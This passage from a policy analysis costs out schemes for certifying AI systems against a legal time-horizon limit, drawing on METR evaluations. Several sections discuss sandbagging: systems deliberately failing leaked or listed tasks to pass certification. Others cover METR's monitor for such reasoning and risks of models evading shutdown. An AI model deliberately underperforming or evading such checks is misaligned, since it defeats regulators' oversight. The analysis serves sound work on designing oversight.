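Consistency also doesn't help if the tasks differ from the work the legislature cares about. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of research task that AI systems complete 80% of the time inside the companies. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. These are one commentator's calculations, he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a general capability score. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and specialists may be up to ten times faster. But even after a tenfold allowance for this, the remaining gap of three or four times would be larger than any distance from the limit in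 the examples here, and a regulator would need data from real work to measure it.

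## Which certification schemes are affordable

A law would require a test for every system developers release, so a certification scheme has to be affordable across all of those tests. Some schemes require buying new tasks for each system and others require buying them only once, so their relative cost depends on the number of systems.

### How many systems need testing

The best guide to how many systems would need certifying each year is the update log on METR's results page, which lists about 18 newly measured systems in the 12 months to 8 May 2026. METR also names three recent models it had not yet measured (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and warns that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. That makes at least 21 notable systems a year. A law would also cover releases that METR never considered, such as smaller versions of a model, so the total could easily reach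 40. The calculations below use 20.

A single team could just about test 20 systems a year, since evaluations of two weeks each would take 40 weeks. METR has been slower. On 6 October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* still listed 8 May as the last logged update, although METR had separately published its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Inspecting a company more closely takes far more staff. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Twenty such visits a year would occupy about 18 full-time researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.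 A time-horizon test measures something narrower, but a regulator can publish the pass mark and the result.

### Six schemes at the same prices

All six schemes start from the unit costs given earlier. An 8-hour task costs $8,400 to write and time. If a run costs $40 per hour of task length, each system's six runs of that task cost about $2,500, including review. The slope is 0.6, the run correlation is 0.7, and the target for each scheme is a 5% false clearance rate and 80% power.

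- The *sharp test* uses 497 new tasks for every system, enough to clear one at 6 h 24 min four times in five.
- The *coarse test* uses 52 new tasks for every system, enough to clear one at 4 hours. It clears a system that completes less than about 40% of runs, declares it over the limit above about 60%, and reports "unresolved" in between.
- The *staged test* applies Wald's stopping rule to the 4-hour comparison. Across the seven horizons in the earlier table of averages, it uses about 25 tasks per system. Unused tasks go to the next system, so over a year early stopping saves writing and timing as well as runs.
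- The *official list* has 33 published tasks, and the law defines the horizon as performance on them.
- The *secret bank* has 663 unpublished tasks, and every system attempts each of them once.
- The *lower limit* moves the legal line from 8 hours to 2 and uses 52 new 2-hour tasks for every system.

| Scheme | Tasks written in the first year | First-year cost, 20 systems | Each further system | Band left unresolved | Main way it fails |
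|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp test | 9,940 | $108 million | $5.4 million | 6 h 24 min to 8 h | Shared error is wider than the band |
| Coarse test | 1,040 | $11 million | $570,000 | 4 h to 16 h | No verdict on systems near the limit |
| Staged test | about 580 | $6 million | $270,000 | 4 h to 8 h | Some tests run very long |
| Official list | 33 | $1.9 million | $80,000 | 6 h 24 min to 8 h, on the list only | Developers can prepare for the tasks |
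| Secret bank | 663 | $12 million | $340,000 | 6 h 24 min to 8 h | Leaks distort later verdicts |
| Lower limit | 1,040 (2-hour) | $2.8 million | $140,000 | 1 h to 2 h | Refuses systems far below 8 hours |

The coarse test has a wider band than the others because it has a third verdict, for systems that do neither well enough to show they are over the limit nor badly enough to show they are under it. A 16-hour system does well enough to show it is over the limit about 80% of the time. The staged test's first-year figure includes a reserve of about 100 tasks because a few tests run to several times the average length.

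The sharp test costs nine times as much as the secret bank for the same band. Its baselines alone would take 318,000 hours, or about 160 people working for a year. Even then, the result might be less precise than it appears. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. A system measured at 6 h 24 min would then come out between 8 h 11 min and 9 h 24 min, over the limit. A statute can fix one timing rule, but spending $108 million a year on distinctions smaller than the effect of that choice would be hard to defend.

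Setting the limit at 2 hours instead of 8 makes certification cheaper for the regulator but restricts developers more. GPT-5, which METR measured at 3 h 34 min, would be well over the 2-hour limit, although its horizon is less than half of 8 hours. The lower limit also gives the legislature warning before models reach 8 hours. That fourfold margin lasts about six months if horizons double every 89 days, and 13 months if they double every 196 days.

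### What sharing a bank saves

The secret bank is affordable because the regulator pays only once to write and baseline its tasks. The next table shows that cost, about $5.6 million, divided among the systems that use the bank before the regulator has to replace it.

| Systems tested with the bank | Share of writing and baselines | Runs and review | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.6 million | $340,000 | $5.9 million |
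| 5 | $1.1 million | $340,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10 | $560,000 | $340,000 | $900,000 |
| 20 | $280,000 | $340,000 | $620,000 |
| 40 | $140,000 | $340,000 | $480,000 |

When 20 systems share the task bank, a test that can detect a 1.25-fold difference from the legal limit costs about as much per system as a coarse test with new tasks. Part of the saving comes from running each task only once. With the tasks already paid for, running each of 497 tasks six times would cost $1.2 million per system, compared with $340,000 for running each of 663 tasks once.

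Stopping tests early makes the bank even cheaper to use for most systems. Under Wald's rule, with 6 h 24 min as the alternative to 8 hours, the regulator would need about 47 tasks on average to refuse a 16-hour system and 118 to clear a 4-hour one. For a system at 6 h 24 min, it would need about 410, and roughly one test in six would use up the bank without reaching a verdict. Developers whose systems are far from the limit would therefore pay $25,000 to $60,000 for their runs, and only those with systems near it would pay more.

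### How a bank wears out

Tasks need repair even if nobody outside ever sees them. In January 2026, ten months after publishing its first time horizons, METR removed or revised 40% of its original tasks, usually because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that a system could exploit. About half of the revised tasks got a new human completion time. Replacing a fifth of a 663-task bank each year would cost a regulator about $1.1 million, and replacing half would cost $2.8 million.

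Keeping tasks secret is harder than maintaining them, because every run sends a task to the computers that host the model. METR uses its private tasks only where the provider promises zero data retention, which means keeping no record of them. Developers don't always offer this. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could get the model's visible reasoning only through a connection without that promise. A regulator that wanted to read a model's reasoning on secret tasks would need the power to demand both access to the reasoning and zero data retention.

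Leaked tasks hurt the developer in a certification test, because failures count towards clearance and a model accidentally trained on the tasks fails fewer of them. In ordinary benchmarks, leaks help the developer by raising the model's score. Suppose one task in ten has leaked, and a system with a horizon of 6 h 24 min always completes the leaked ones. Its success rate rises from 45% to about 51%, and its chance of clearance on the 663-task bank falls from 80% to about 2%.

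A dishonest developer could train its system to recognise leaked tasks and fail them. If one in ten tasks leaked and a system exactly at the limit failed all of those, its success rate would fall to 45%, and it would pass certification about four times in five instead of one time in twenty. A system might also deliberately underperform on its own, without any leak. METR thinks GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised a METR task. METR found no signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, but it considers this weak evidence. The AI monitor it used for part of that search had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning.

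The regulator could look for leaks by comparing each system's results on new and old tasks. With 133 new tasks and 530 old ones, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points. But if a system at the limit deliberately failed a tenth of the old tasks, the gap would be only 5 points, which is enough to change the verdict but too small to detect reliably. It is cheaper to prevent leaks by testing each system on only a random part of the task bank and making deliberate underperformance an offence.

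An official task list doesn't need to stay secret, but it is much easier to cheat. A system at the limit that deliberately failed two of the listed tasks it normally completes would pass more than nine times in ten. A system with a 16-hour time horizon would have to deliberately fail six or seven to pass as often. The list works only if the regulator can trust the developer, or can catch a system that fails listed tasks but completes similar new ones.

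A developer that chose its own scaffold could get a low result without retraining the model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex software as the scaffold, compared with 2 h 42 min with METR's own. The two task sets weren't identical, but the difference is large enough that the regulator needs to choose the scaffold in every scheme.

### Limits of 1, 40 and 160 hours

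The next table scales the first-year costs to limits of different lengths. The lower limit is always a quarter of the one the legislature cares about.

| Scheme | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp test | $14 million | $108 million | $540 million | $2.2 billion |
| Coarse test | $1.4 million | $11 million | $57 million | $230 million |
| Staged test | $0.8 million | $6 million | $30 million | $120 million |
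| Official list | $0.2 million | $1.9 million | $10 million | $38 million |
| Secret bank | $1.5 million | $12 million | $62 million | $250 million |
| Lower limit | about $13 million | $2.8 million | $14 million | $57 million |

The cost estimates for 1 hour are probably too low, because setting up a task and reviewing a run take some minimum time however short the task is. The lower limit of 15 minutes is the exception to the pattern, because it falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI. If the slope there were 0.1, the regulator would need about 1,900 tasks of 15 minutes for each system, and testing at 15 minutes would cost about nine times as much as testing at 1 hour.

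At 160 hours, finding enough people is a bigger problem than the cost. Timing people on the secret bank would take about 210 person-years, and the coarse test with new tasks would take about 330. An organisation the size of METR could manage only the official list, at about 11 person-years. The calculation also assumes a supply of month-long tasks that nobody has written. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than writing another task of a familiar type, but the result gives a regulator no reason to expect AI to make long tasks cheaper soon.

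### METR's safety judgement on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The closest thing to a certification so far is METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although no law was involved. METR asked whether the model, or anything OpenAI might build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own while evading shutdown.

METR measured the model's horizon at 2 h 42 min, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It then projected the horizon forward.

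1. METR resampled its data many times. Each time, it estimated both the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had been growing.
2. It started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for that long.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

This gave a worst case of 13 h 25 min by April 2026. METR thought that most other projection methods would give results below 20 hours. It judged that a system below 20 hours would pose little risk of either kind, partly because it would still fail most tasks that take an expert longer than that. METR also argues that a tenfold speed-up leaves people almost no time to check the AI's code, since reading code closely takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas.

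The judgement didn't need a precise measurement, because 20 hours is more than seven times 2 h 42 min. Even with all cheating counted as success and the seven faulty tasks left out, the upper bound was 17.4 hours. The suite couldn't have settled a close case, because even a hypothetical agent that METR built to match the best result any system achieved on each task had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 h 35 min without the faulty tasks.

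The margin also depended on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified, that the company hadn't suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide its reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on private information, and it says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A year later, Mother Jones still found that METR's access to companies fell far short of the independence required of bank examiners.

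A wide margin can disappear in months. By March 2026, METR's headline horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 h 59 min, and 20 hours is only 1.7 times that. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein urged readers to take the warnings about noise in that figure seriously. METR's projection covered only OpenAI, so Anthropic's model doesn't refute it. In April, METR's preliminary figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours, well under the worst case. But in May, METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes 20 hours.

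At the faster rate of growth, a sevenfold margin lasts about eight and a half months and a 1.7-fold margin lasts about two. A certificate covering a developer's next six months would need a margin of about four, so under an 8-hour limit only systems with time horizons below about 1 h 55 min would qualify. Specialists can underestimate this growth. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that software forecasts made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 seemed much too conservative by the following month.

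### What a wrong verdict costs

Testing is cheap next to what a large developer spends on research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A coarse test costs $570,000, about as much as the 90th-percentile researcher's agents cost in 25 days. Assuming a model costs $100 million to develop, the coarse test adds 0.6% and the sharp test with new tasks adds 5%. At a 160-hour limit, even the coarse test would add 11%. A university group or a small open-source developer would find $570,000 prohibitive, so a flat fee would favour the largest companies.

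A wrongful refusal prevents a developer from using a legal system. For a system at 6 h 24 min, using the sharp test instead of the coarse one raises the chance of clearance from 20% to 80% and costs $4.8 million more. The sharp test is therefore worth buying if a refusal would cost the developer more than about $8 million. Large companies would often pay that much to avoid a delay of a few weeks, which is a reason to let developers pay for a bigger test. A system at the limit has a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, whatever the size of the test.

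A false clearance puts the public at risk, and the regulator can make one less likely without using a narrow band. Cutting the false clearance rate from 5% to 0.1% would take about 130 tasks instead of 52 and cost about $840,000 more per system. For a system exactly at the limit, this is worth doing if a false clearance would cause more than about $17 million of harm. People who want the law because they fear a catastrophe would put the harm far higher. To prevent false clearances, a stricter pass mark is more useful to the regulator than a narrower band.

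A refusal protects people less if the benchmark overstates what systems can do in practice. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that take 4 to 8. If the typical tasks in those ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is only a little over 2 hours. Naam treats such gaps as proof that the benchmark charts mislead, and a developer refused at 8 hours could make the same complaint. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR instead treated the gap as an extra margin of safety, taking its benchmark figure as a rough upper bound because agents usually do worse in real settings. OpenAI's completion rates are also rising fast, from 23% and 13% in March.

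### Sharp lines and coarse ones

A sharp legal limit is predictable. Developers know before they start training which horizon they must stay under, and officials have little room to favour one company over another. Developers whose systems have the same horizon also have the same obligations, which matters when a licence is worth billions.

A test can't quite guarantee the same result for two systems with identical horizons near the legal limit. The table shows how often one would pass and the other fail if two developers submitted such systems and the regulator drew separate tasks for each.

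| True horizon of both systems | Different verdicts, coarse test | Different verdicts, sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 32% | less than 1% |
| 6 h 24 min | 32% | 32% |
| 7 h 16 min | 18% | 40% |

The sharp test treats the two 4-hour systems equally. At 7 h 16 min, however, it is more arbitrary than the coarse test, which refuses almost every system there. Giving both systems the same tasks from a shared bank would reduce the differences, because an unusually hard draw would affect both similarly.

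The coarse test better reflects what the regulator knows. An "unresolved" result can have its own consequences, such as a temporary licence with monitoring, but someone has to decide what they are. If they are mild, the developer of a 12-hour system could get a temporary licence, because the coarse test would fail to declare that system over the limit more than half the time. If "unresolved" means refusal, the rule is as strict as the sharp one and refuses more legal systems.

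A legislature could set an exact limit in the statute, enforce it with an imprecise test, and publish the pass mark in advance as a number of successes. A developer whose system has a 4-hour time horizon would then know that it had about an 80% chance of passing, and one whose system is at 6 h 24 min would know that it needed to buy more tasks or make a less capable system.
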